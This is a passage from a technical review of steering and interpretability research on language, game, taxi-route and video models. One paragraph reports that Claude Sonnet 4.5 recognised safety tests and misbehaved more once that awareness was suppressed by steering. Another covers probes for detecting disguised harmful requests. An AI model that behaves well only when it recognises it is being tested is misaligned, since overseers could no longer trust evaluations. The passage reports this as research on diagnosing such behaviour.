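On specificity, Wu and colleagues found that every increase in steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction, whichever method they used. Their benchmark didn't test whether steering reduced general abilities, such as knowledge or mathematics.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. They measured fluency, reading, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness, among other things, and averaged eleven kinds of damage into one figure. Every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage. A-PSR, for example, raised the concept score on Gemma 2 9B by 1.30 out of a possible 2, but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 0.12, with each measure scaled by its range. Within a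 method, increasing the strength generally increased both the effect and the damage.

Yang and colleagues also tested controls built with English data on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 2B, as changes from the unsteered model's score out of 2. In HyperSteer, a second network generates the steering vector from a description of the concept.

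| Method | Concept gain, English → other languages | Relevance lost, English → other | Fluency lost, English → other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

With the difference of averages, the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled in the new languages, even though all four methods appear to generalise perfectly if only the concept is checked. Relevance fell more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods in this comparison, and fluency for 9. A test of generality therefore has to repeat the test of specificity in the new conditions, because the side effects may grow while the intended effect stays the same.

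Weak steering sometimes improved scores that had nothing to do with the intended concept. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, these improvements disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that the vector carried other concepts along with the intended one. Even unintended improvements count as failures when the goal is to set one variable and leave the rest unchanged.

This research rarely covers two of the five tests: whether an edit has the right amount of effect, and whether the effect persists. A score of 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning bridges can't show whether the effect was the right size. The usual methods add the vector again at every token, so the results don't show whether a change made once would last.

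### Google DeepMind's change of course

Disappointing results also led one of the largest interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind, to change what it works on. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler tools could not. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. They expected a detector built on a few meaningful features not to rely on accidental patterns in the data, and so to work better on new disguises.

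Instead, an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About twenty together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Even a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did worse, so the SAE had probably lost some relevant information. The features did help the team find accidental differences between its datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could find such differences with simpler methods too.

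These experiments tested readability and involved no steering. Still, the team weighed them with *AxBench* and other negative results and gave SAE research a lower priority. It reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing uses should be easier to find. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* generalised the lesson, advising researchers to try the simplest methods first.

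The essay's main example is a success for steering. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. Steering was a diagnostic tool here, so it did not have to work on every input, but it did have to change only the model's awareness of being tested. The essay identifies this as the core difficulty, since the edit itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour.

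A commenter on the essay objected that judging research by its near-term uses draws people away from deep scientific discoveries. That loss may be acceptable when the goal is to nudge or diagnose a model. It matters more when the goal is a guarantee, because a vector's success in one audit shows little about why it works or when it would stop working.

### Steerling-8B and concepts built in by design

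The company Guide Labs takes these failures as a reason to build models differently. In its view, researchers use SAEs and probes to look for controls that an ordinary model may never have had. Its 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, passes every prediction through a layer of named concepts. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) explains how to use this layer for steering.

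Each concept has an activation, which says how strongly it is present, and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The logit of every possible next word is a linear function of these. In its simplest form:

logit of word t = Σₖ cₖ (eₖ · uₜ)

Here cₖ is the activation of concept k, eₖ is its embedding, and uₜ is the list of output weights for the word t. Suppose e·u for the concept of landlord-tenant law is 0.5 for the word "lease" and −0.1 for the word "install". Raising the concept's activation by 2 then adds 1 to the logit of "lease" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit of "install", so the odds of "lease" against "install" rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. Because no further layers come between the concept and the output, changing the activation always changes the output probabilities unless e·u is the same for every word. With an ordinary probe, an edit could raise the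 reading without changing the output.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with blank positions and fills them in over several steps. To add a concept, Guide Labs injects its embedding only at the positions that are still blank, so the steering weakens as the text fills in. To remove a concept, it erases the concept's activation before it affects the output. In one demonstration, the prompt "Things to know before you start" led to instructions for installing computer games. Nguyen redirected the output to five other subjects by injecting different concepts.

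Nguyen tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, with a language model as the judge. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell 16 per cent, from 1.633 to 1.371. Guide Labs reports a harmonic mean of 0.997 for the two steered scores and concludes that steering toward a concept doesn't seriously reduce quality.

That figure is not comparable with the scores in *AxBench* because the model, judge and prompts are different, and each answer gets two marks instead of three. It also matches the harmonic mean of the two average marks, whereas Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaged the results, which is stricter. For example, if every answer gets 2 for quality, but half get 2 for the concept and half get 0, the average marks are 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.33. Scoring each answer separately gives 2 for half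 of them and 0 for the rest, an average of 1.

Nguyen criticises prompting as unreliable but did not compare Steerling-8B's steering with prompting, fine-tuning or an ordinary steering vector. An ordinary chat model of the same size would be a fairer test of prompting than Steerling-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions and would probably respond badly to prompts. Nguyen reports success rates only for adding a concept, and gives only examples for removing concepts and combining several. The evaluation also did not check whether adding one concept changed others.

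The linear formula gives the exact change in the logits for only one step. Once the model chooses a word, that word becomes part of the input, and the rest of the network, which is nonlinear, computes new concept activations from it. The formula therefore can't predict how the paragraph will continue. It also doesn't show that the concept labelled as landlord-tenant law contains only landlord-tenant law.

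Cost is another concern. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but says there is no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Steerling-8B, which appeared two months later, is too small to show whether they will. Still, it has the most direct connection between a named variable and an output of any language model discussed here, and an engineer can calculate the variable's effect on the next word in advance.

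### Would cleaner neurons help?

Another reply to the poor results is that researchers have been studying the wrong parts of the models. Cammarata's October 2026 essay argued that single neurons are much easier to interpret than the field believed. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

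If this holds up, people could control a model without training an SAE, which loses information and has dead features. Changing one neuron should also disturb fewer unrelated concepts than adding a vector that touches thousands of neurons. Anyone steering this way would have to watch the neuron's sign, since pushing it from positive to negative could switch on a different function instead of just switching the first one off.

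But even if each neuron has only one function, a concept may still depend on many neurons. Landlord-tenant law might depend on hundreds, each responsible for a small part, so setting one of them would do very little. Arad and colleagues' distinction would also still apply, because a neuron that responds only to bridges may have no influence on whether the model writes about them. Physical quantities add a problem of scale, since we could know that a neuron responds only to fast balls without knowing what value stands for 10 centimetres per second. Rerunning *AxBench* with single neurons in place of SAE features would directly test how much the cleaner labels help with control.

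## Othello-GPT and TaxiGPT, two small models whose true state is known

In Othello, the list of moves determines where every disc is and which moves are legal next, so researchers can change a model's internal representation of one square and count the mistakes that follow. Scores for steering a language model usually depend on a judge's opinion. The argument for programmable models is therefore unlikely to be tested under better conditions than a board game provides.

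### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, was given only lists of squares such as C5 and D6, with no description of the board, the two colours or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent afterwards. The researchers also trained a version without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It did almost as well, which showed that the model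 had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A probe with a hidden layer, which can pick up more complicated patterns, got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer.

### One edit, step by step

Suppose Black opens at C5, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. It is White's turn, and the middle of the board looks like this:

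| | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Row C | empty | black |
| Row D | black | black |
| Row E | white | black |

White has three legal moves. C4 traps the disc on D4, C6 traps the one on D5, and E6 traps the one on E5, in each case against White's disc on E4. To make the model treat D4 as white, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the list of moves (here just C5) and stop partway through the layers.
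2. Read the board with the probe, which should report a black disc on D4.
3. Change the activations in many small steps, each chosen to make the probe more confident that D4 is white.
4. Let the next layer run, make the same change to its activations, and continue in this way to the last layer.
5. Compare the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

With D4 white, C4 no longer traps a disc, so it becomes illegal. B6, D6 and F6 become legal because White can now trap a disc against D4, and C6 and E6 stay legal. If the edit had no effect and the model still predicted its original three moves, it would make four errors by predicting one illegal move and missing three legal ones. The error count measures both the edit's effect and its specificity, because an edit that also disturbed predictions for other moves would add errors.

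Over 1,000 test positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They also worked on boards unlike any in the training data. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The board in the example is also unreachable, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white.

Step 4 matters because the model partly undoes the edit. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change held only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Later layers still use information from before the edit, so overwriting the variable in one place may not be enough.

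### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so its representation of a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. When they trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

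The edit also became much simpler, because it no longer needed a search. To turn D4 white on White's turn, the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. Such additions reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 for changing a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 for removing one. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model holds a second copy of the board by deleting the probe's directions from one layer and training a new probe on what was left. The new probe was right 33 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three options, so that layer had no second linear copy of the board.

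Othello-GPT may still have more than one way to compute legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often computes them in an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the model's internal board still worked in late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. But a guarantee based on that board would also have to cover any way of computing moves that doesn't depend on it.

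Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, changed several squares at once in the model's internal board and still got almost no errors. To do this, they searched through combinations of steering strengths for each test position. Picking the best combination requires knowing the correct moves, which is easy in Othello and usually impossible elsewhere. They also showed that the 192 directions for the board (64 squares with three states each) can be built by combining one vector per square with one per state.

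The rules can be an internal variable too. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one model on both standard Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost trapped discs. The same list of moves can therefore produce two different boards. Directions from one game's probe worked almost as well for editing the board in the other game, so the model represents the board in largely the same way in both. A small group of components in its fourth and fifth layers determines which rules it applies. When the moves so far fitted both games, the model gave standard Othello's moves 48 per cent of the probability it placed on next moves legal in only one game. Steering these components raised that share to 68 per cent or cut it to 1 per cent. Setting the board correctly is therefore not enough if the model applies the wrong rules.

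### A taxi that seemed to have no map

Manhattan's streets also have a known state, but the first evaluation of a world model learned from routes through them was negative. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides. Each sequence gave the origin and destination, followed by turns such as N or SW. Their largest training set contained 91 million random walks through the streets.

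The random-walk model nearly always predicted legal next turns, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection 99 per cent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Adding random mistakes to real routes at the model's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the result. The model also performed badly on detours. When they replaced three-quarters of its moves with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only about half of the rides remained valid. They concluded that its world model was incoherent.

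Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model in September and called it TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. Using the resulting directions, they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy each.

They could also move the taxi. If it was at intersection X, they made it appear to be at T with a single edit in one layer:

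h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

Here u_X and u_T are the directions for the two intersections. Both were one move from the destination but required different turns, so the model's next turn showed which intersection it was using as the taxi's position. With the edit, the model took the correct turn for T in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time when the edit used randomly chosen intersections. In a larger test, 94 per cent of intersections passed in more than half of their scenes, but only 66 per cent passed in all of them.

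The method the researchers used to find the directions mattered a great deal. The table includes another of Vafa and colleagues' models, trained on shortest paths.

| Training routes | Source of directions | Positions read correctly | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | Averages | 99.7% | 93.0% |
| Random walks | Linear probe | 98.1% | 59.0% at most |
| Shortest paths | Averages | 53.9% | 35.5% |
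| Shortest paths | Linear probe | 92.3% | 20.5% |

In the shortest-path model, the probe that read the position more accurately was worse at controlling it. The model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time, so excellent performance on its ordinary task did not mean that anyone could reliably set its internal position.

TaxiGPT's streets passed a test similar to Peper and colleagues' condition that a model's step forward should match the real one. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's reading grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets.

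The model also has a "goal compass", a pair of directions that represent the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Removing it reduced the share of long trips that reached their destination from 94 to 23 per cent, while more than 99 per cent of turns stayed legal, which is good evidence that the effect was specific. Setting the compass to a chosen bearing at every move produced a course that was off by a median of 18 degrees over up to 12 moves. The street layout would have allowed an error of about 1 degree, so the control had the right kind of effect but was imprecise.

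### When features overlap

TaxiGPT has directions for 4,516 intersections, but its activations at each layer consist of only 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so some must overlap, which researchers call superposition. The average cosine similarity between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 0.67. Moving the activations 10 units along one intersection's direction therefore also raises the reading for a neighbour with that similarity by 6.7.

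Suppose the true intersection has the direction (1, 0) and a wrong one has (0.67, 0.74). Activations of (10, 0) give a reading of 10 for the true intersection and 6.7 for the wrong one. Adding noise of (0, 3) raises the wrong reading to 8.9, still below 10. But if the position signal weakens to (4, 0), the same noise gives readings of 4 and 4.9, so the wrong intersection has the higher reading.

Beckmann and colleagues found that TaxiGPT went wrong in this way. The position signal became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such states made up 0.1 per cent of states in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the test behind the strange map, but they produced 57 per cent of the rides that left the map. Because these errors were concentrated in particular situations, they could distort the reconstructed map more than randomly scattered errors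 would.

In about a quarter of the illegal moves, an overlapping wrong intersection had the strongest reading. In 29 per cent, the signal was so weak that an almost unrelated intersection did. In another 24 per cent, the true intersection still had the strongest reading, but weaker signals from other intersections made an illegal turn likely. These cases are the most worrying for anyone monitoring a model, because a monitor that reported only the strongest reading would have shown the correct position just before the mistake. Removing the weaker signals here cut the probability of an illegal turn by 90 per cent.

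Many other errors do no visible harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so when the model confuses two of them, its next move is often still legal. This makes the model more robust, but a test of legality can therefore miss an edit that has disturbed the position.

Beckmann and colleagues tried to repair the model by adding the true intersection's direction after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. These gains support their diagnosis, but the correct position came from outside the model, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. A real taxi could get its position from GPS, but the repair's reliability would then also depend on the GPS.

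The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Vafa and colleagues judged the model by its routes, which are unreliable regardless of its internal map. Beckmann and colleagues showed that this map was sound but that the model often failed to locate itself on it. Without this finding, an engineer would try to fix the map instead of the way the model locates itself.

A more reliable model is not always easier to control. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes narrower models trained for longer on the same random walks. Beckmann and colleagues found that these models made fewer illegal moves than TaxiGPT, but that moving the taxi worked at fewer intersections.

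### What small worlds leave out

Random games and random walks expose a model to many situations that purposeful behaviour avoids. Vafa and colleagues tested a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the model treated the two openings differently, and it broke down as soon as they forced unusual moves. The version trained on random games did well on both tests. Most text and video records people and objects doing ordinary things, so in this respect it probably resembles championship games more than random ones.

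Researchers can also label every state of a small world. Beckmann and colleagues could collect activations from many visits to each intersection because there were only a few thousand intersections and they always knew where the taxi was. Nobody can list every state of a street scene in a video. A language model has to fit far more than a few thousand concepts into its activations, so its features have more opportunities to overlap. Many of those concepts also have no agreed correct value.

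The scoring also requires unusually little precision in the size of an edit. An Othello square has three possible states, so an edit only has to push the activations far enough for the model to treat the disc as white. An edit to a ball's speed, which can take any value, can overshoot as well as fall short. The Othello experiments also checked only the next move, so they don't show whether an edit would last through a longer prediction.

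## Speed, direction and plausibility inside video models

The physics engine of a video game stores a ball's velocity in one place, and every calculation involving the ball uses that value. Changing it changes the ball's path and whatever the ball later hits. A video encoder learns from footage alone, so it is never given such a value. Sonia Joseph, who has since founded World Mechanics, and seven colleagues looked for such variables in video encoders for their paper *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. They studied V-JEPA 2 in three sizes and VideoMAE-v2, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos.

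### Reading motion layer by layer

Joseph and colleagues made 392 short clips of a single ball rolling in a straight line without friction, covering 8 directions, 7 speeds and 7 starting positions. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all patches (the small blocks into which the network divides a video) and fitted linear probes to the result. They scored most of the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean value.

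The probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network. Physical plausibility became readable at the same depth. The researchers tested this with IntPhys, a set of matched clips in which an object either behaves normally or does something impossible, such as vanishing or turning from a cube into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy rose sharply from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to between 85 and 95 per cent. It peaked in the middle layers and then fell towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the depth of this jump the Physics Emergence Zone. Probes for detecting shuffled frames followed a similar pattern, but probes for counting objects and classifying images did not, so the jump isn't a general effect of depth.

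The early result for speed is weaker than it sounds because each of V-JEPA 2's patches covers two consecutive frames, which gives the network some information about movement before it has computed anything. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a network has learned a variable only if no equally simple function could read it from the input, and speed may fail that condition. Direction is a better candidate for a learned variable. In early layers, its signals are tied to particular places in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer model, direction becomes readable from single patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half.

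The encoders seem to represent an object's direction of motion separately from the plausibility of its path, whereas a physics engine would use the same velocity to move a ball and to check whether its path was possible. The activation directions that the plausibility probes used overlapped by only 7 to 13 per cent with those for motion direction, about what two random sets of the same sizes would share. A programmer might therefore change a ball's direction while the model's plausibility estimate still reflects the old one. Both abilities do depend on short-range attention, which passes information between nearby patches. When Joseph and colleagues blocked it in the Physics Emergence Zone, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and plausibility accuracy from 78 to 62 per cent, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed.

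Other experiments give the depth result mixed support. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed several video models at four depths. Plausibility was generally hardest to read in the early layers, but on the newer benchmark IntPhys2, a linear probe did best on V-JEPA 2's last layer. A scene counted as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores. The linear probe was correct on 39 per cent of scenes, and a more powerful probe that could follow changes over time was correct on 66 per cent. Where plausibility appears to be, and how clearly, therefore depends on the benchmark and the probe, which makes it harder to choose a layer to edit.

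### Why one vector cannot turn a ring

In the Physics Emergence Zone, many neurons respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the whole circle. Neuroscientists call this a population code, because the direction can be read only from the group. Its simplest version needs two numbers:

h = (cos θ, sin θ)

A ball moving right gives (1, 0), and one moving up gives (0, 1). Suppose we want to turn every ball a quarter-turn anticlockwise.

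| Motion now | Motion wanted | Vector to add |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1, 0) | Up (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Up (0, 1) | Left (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Left (−1, 0) | Down (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Down (0, −1) | Right (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

No single vector does all four jobs, and their average is zero. The edit has to depend on the ball's current direction. For a turn through an angle φ, activations (x, y) must become

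(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

Sending every ball upwards is easier, because a large enough push towards "up" outweighs the original direction. Adding (0, 5) turns "right" into (1, 5), which is 11 degrees short of "up". But the activations are now about five times as long, and may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

V-JEPA 2's representation of direction is more complicated than a single ring, and changing the ring alone did little to steer the model. Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe for direction, removed the part of the activations it used, and fitted another probe to what remained, repeating this until the probes predicted direction poorly. They found roughly 40 to 50 independent features for direction in the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output.

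Suppose a network stores direction in 20 identical rings, and a probe averages them. If we turn one ring from right to up, the average becomes (0.95, 0.05), and its direction changes by only 3 degrees. Turning 10 rings changes it by 45 degrees, and turning all 20 changes it by 90.

The steering experiment gave a similar result. Joseph and colleagues edited the parts of the activations that their probes used so that every probe would read a chosen direction. They checked the edit with a new probe trained on different clips. Before the edit, its readings were 83 degrees from the target on average. Editing along one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, while editing along 20 reduced it to 12 degrees.

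This shows that people can set a probe's reading, even when that probe wasn't used to make the edit. Joseph and colleagues didn't run V-JEPA 2's predictor on the edited activations to see where it put the ball next, so the result doesn't show that people can set the ball's predicted motion. The number of dimensions is uncertain for the same reason. Repeated probing finds every copy of the direction, including copies that the predictor may not use. If the predictor used only 3 of the 20 rings, changing those 3 would be enough to change its prediction.

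### Is direction readable earlier?

Another ICML 2026 paper, *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, reports that direction is readable much earlier in the same 24-layer model. On 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion, a probe identified the direction with 96 per cent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 per cent by layer 7.

The disagreement may come mostly from different standards for calling direction readable. Choosing one of eight directions is easier than measuring an angle, and a probe that uses the whole frame can combine the local signals that Joseph and colleagues also found in early layers. The clips differ too, so a proper comparison would run both kinds of probe on both sets of clips. Later layers look more promising for control, because an edit at layer 4 might have to change separate signals for each part of the frame that the ball crosses.

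The paper also reports that direction is spread over 57 per cent of the latent dimensions, or about 580 of the 1,024 numbers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with a count of a few dozen features, since a single direction in activation space can involve hundreds of numbers. But an edit that changes so many numbers could disturb something else in many ways.

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* goes beyond probing, using three families of intervention and four matched controls. Removing the direction subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. The ratio was 54 in a larger version of V-JEPA 2, but only 5.3 on real footage from the Kinetics dataset. These ratios are good evidence that the model relies on the subspace, though they don't give the absolute size of the effect. Removing a variable is also a weaker test than setting it, because it can show that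 the model needs the variable but reveals little about how accurately the variable controls the model's behavior.

The paper's portability tests check whether a variable found in one setting carries over to another. The subspaces aligned only moderately (0.35) but retained nearly all of their causal effect (0.99), so the variable's role seems more stable than its location. An engineer might therefore have to find the subspace for direction again in each new setting, but could reasonably expect it to have a causal effect there too.

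### Steering a judgement of plausibility

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to steer plausibility in the base version of VideoMAE, which has 12 layers. A linear probe at layer 5 distinguished possible clips from impossible ones with 70 per cent accuracy. Alam scaled the probe's weight vector to length 1 and added it, at various strengths, to the activations of every patch.

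Before any edit, the probe classified about three-quarters of the test clips as impossible, though only half were. At strength 5, it classified every clip as impossible, so the edit changed the classification of a quarter of them. At strength −5, it classified every clip as possible, so the edit changed the classification of three-quarters.

Alam presents this as control over the model's physical reasoning, but adding a probe's direction to the activations necessarily raises the probe's reading, even if the rest of the network doesn't use plausibility. The reading rises by the same amount for every clip, so a large enough addition puts every clip on the same side of the probe's decision boundary.

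The probe reads layer 5, so adding the vector after that layer could not change its classifications. The lack of change therefore doesn't support Alam's inference that the relevant representation sits at layer 5 or earlier. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because their effect survived further processing before reaching the probe. This is still modest evidence, since each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so part of an added vector usually reaches later layers.

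Even if the edit did change the model's own judgement, that would be different from changing the physics the model simulates. "Impossible" is a label for a whole clip, and it applies whether a ball vanishes, jumps across the room or passes through a wall. A predictor given only that label has no particular future to predict. Gravity, by contrast, has a value, and halving it should make a dropped ball take about 1.4 times as long to land. Alam's method doesn't produce video or predict later frames, and Alam leaves decoding the edited activations into video to future work.

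### Pushing a direction and measuring the output

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, did decode edited latent states, using small networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow. Fluids are convenient here because a program can calculate the correct quantities exactly from any picture of the flow. Two of them are the energy E and the enstrophy Z, which measures how strongly the fluid swirls. Modgil summarised each flow by two numbers:

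loudness = log E

shape = log(Z/E)

The shape is high when much of the energy is in small swirls. Doubling the velocity everywhere multiplies both E and Z by four, so the loudness rises by log 4 and the shape doesn't change. A control for loudness should also change the loudness without changing the shape.

In an exploratory experiment, Modgil found a direction from which a probe could read the shape almost perfectly, but pushing the latent state along it did not change the decoded flow. This trained network behaved like the two-number example at the start of the report, in which the reading rose but the prediction stayed the same.

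Modgil then built networks in which the decoder received information about overall loudness only through a small separate code. All 8 had a working loudness control. Of 5 newly trained networks, 3 had a working shape control, one short of the target Modgil had set in advance. To count as a control, a direction had to change the intended quantity steadily, change the other one little, keep the flow realistic, and produce a flow that showed the intended change when encoded again. None of the work above applies a test this strict to motion direction in V-JEPA 2. Such a test would need a decoder or a predictor whose output could be measured.

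In Modgil's first study, a JEPA trained on the flow did not organise its latent state around fluid quantities well enough to meet the criteria set in advance. Probes read enstrophy better from another JEPA, which was trained on invented dynamics that no fluid follows. Being able to read a physical quantity from a model therefore doesn't show that the model learned the physics. The study used small networks and one kind of flow, and Modgil does not claim that the results carry over to larger models.

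### When training recovers the true variables

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) addresses the question with a theorem. LeJEPA is a JEPA with the same bell-curve safeguard against collapse as LeWorldModel. V-JEPA 2 uses a different safeguard, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Let z be the list of the world's N true variables, g the unknown process that turns them into images, and f the encoder. The encoder's latent state is then h(z) = f(g(z)). Klindt and colleagues assume that:

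1. the variables are independent, and each changes independently of the others;
2. their distribution stays the same over time;
3. the next value of a variable is a function of its own current value, plus independent noise.

For the main theorem, they also assume that each variable follows a standard bell curve, and that the next value is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh bell-shaped noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, says how similar successive moments are. Training minimises the average squared distance between h(z′) and h(z), while keeping h(z) in a standard bell-shaped distribution with N dimensions. According to the theorem, this distance is always at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that minimum if and only if

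h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder has then undone the whole process that turned the variables into images, apart from a rotation.

The proof works because any curvature in how a feature depends on a variable makes the feature harder to predict, which increases the training loss. If ρ is 0.9, a feature proportional to a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next. A purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one 0.729. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds satisfying the three assumptions, the bell curve is the only distribution for which every best encoder is linear in this way.

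A rolling ball breaks the first and third assumptions because its next position depends on its current speed. Direction of motion poses another problem because it is an angle, which returns to its starting value after a full turn. Klindt and colleagues list dependent variables and variables that don't lie along a straight line among the open questions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) covers a wider class of worlds, in which a variable can depend on several others at the previous step, and examines when training on actions as well as images recovers the true state.

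The guarantee also weakens when training falls short of the minimum. Write δ for the gap in the loss and ε for how far the spread of the latent states is from the ideal. The average squared error in the recovered variables is then at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ε = 0, δ = 0.018 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is 0.11. With ρ = 0.99, it is about 1.7, a weak guarantee for variables with variance 1. Neighbouring video frames are usually very similar, so their ρ is close to 1.

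In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout recovered up to 2,048 variables almost perfectly. Klindt and colleagues then tried images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. When they drew the joint angles from a bell curve, the R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from an arm trained to reach targets, a linear readout from neighbouring frames recovered one joint with an R² of 0.71 and the other not at all. Frames further apart gave better results, but still worse than the bell-curve data. Klindt and colleagues recommend training on something closer to random exploration. The Othello experiments gave a similar result, since the model trained on random games had the more consistent board.

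### A rotation away from separate variables

The rotation Q is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner whose costs don't depend on rotation, such as one that measures distance to a goal, finds the same plan in the latent space as it would with the true variables. But a programmer wants to change one variable at a time. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give the example of a household robot that has to move a cup without moving a nearby knife. Let c and k be the positions of the two, and suppose the encoder has rotated them by 45 degrees:

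h₁ = (c − k)/√2 and h₂ = (c + k)/√2

Raising h₁ by 1 moves the cup by 0.71 and the knife by −0.71. The model encodes both positions exactly, but changing either latent number moves both objects.

A probe would solve this if someone had labelled examples of the cup's position. Its weights would be (0.71, 0.71), and adding that vector to the latent state would move the cup by 1 without moving the knife. When the encoder is a rotation of independent variables, the same direction can be used to read a variable and to set it. This is the best theoretical case for programmable models in the work described here, but its assumptions fail even for a rolling ball.

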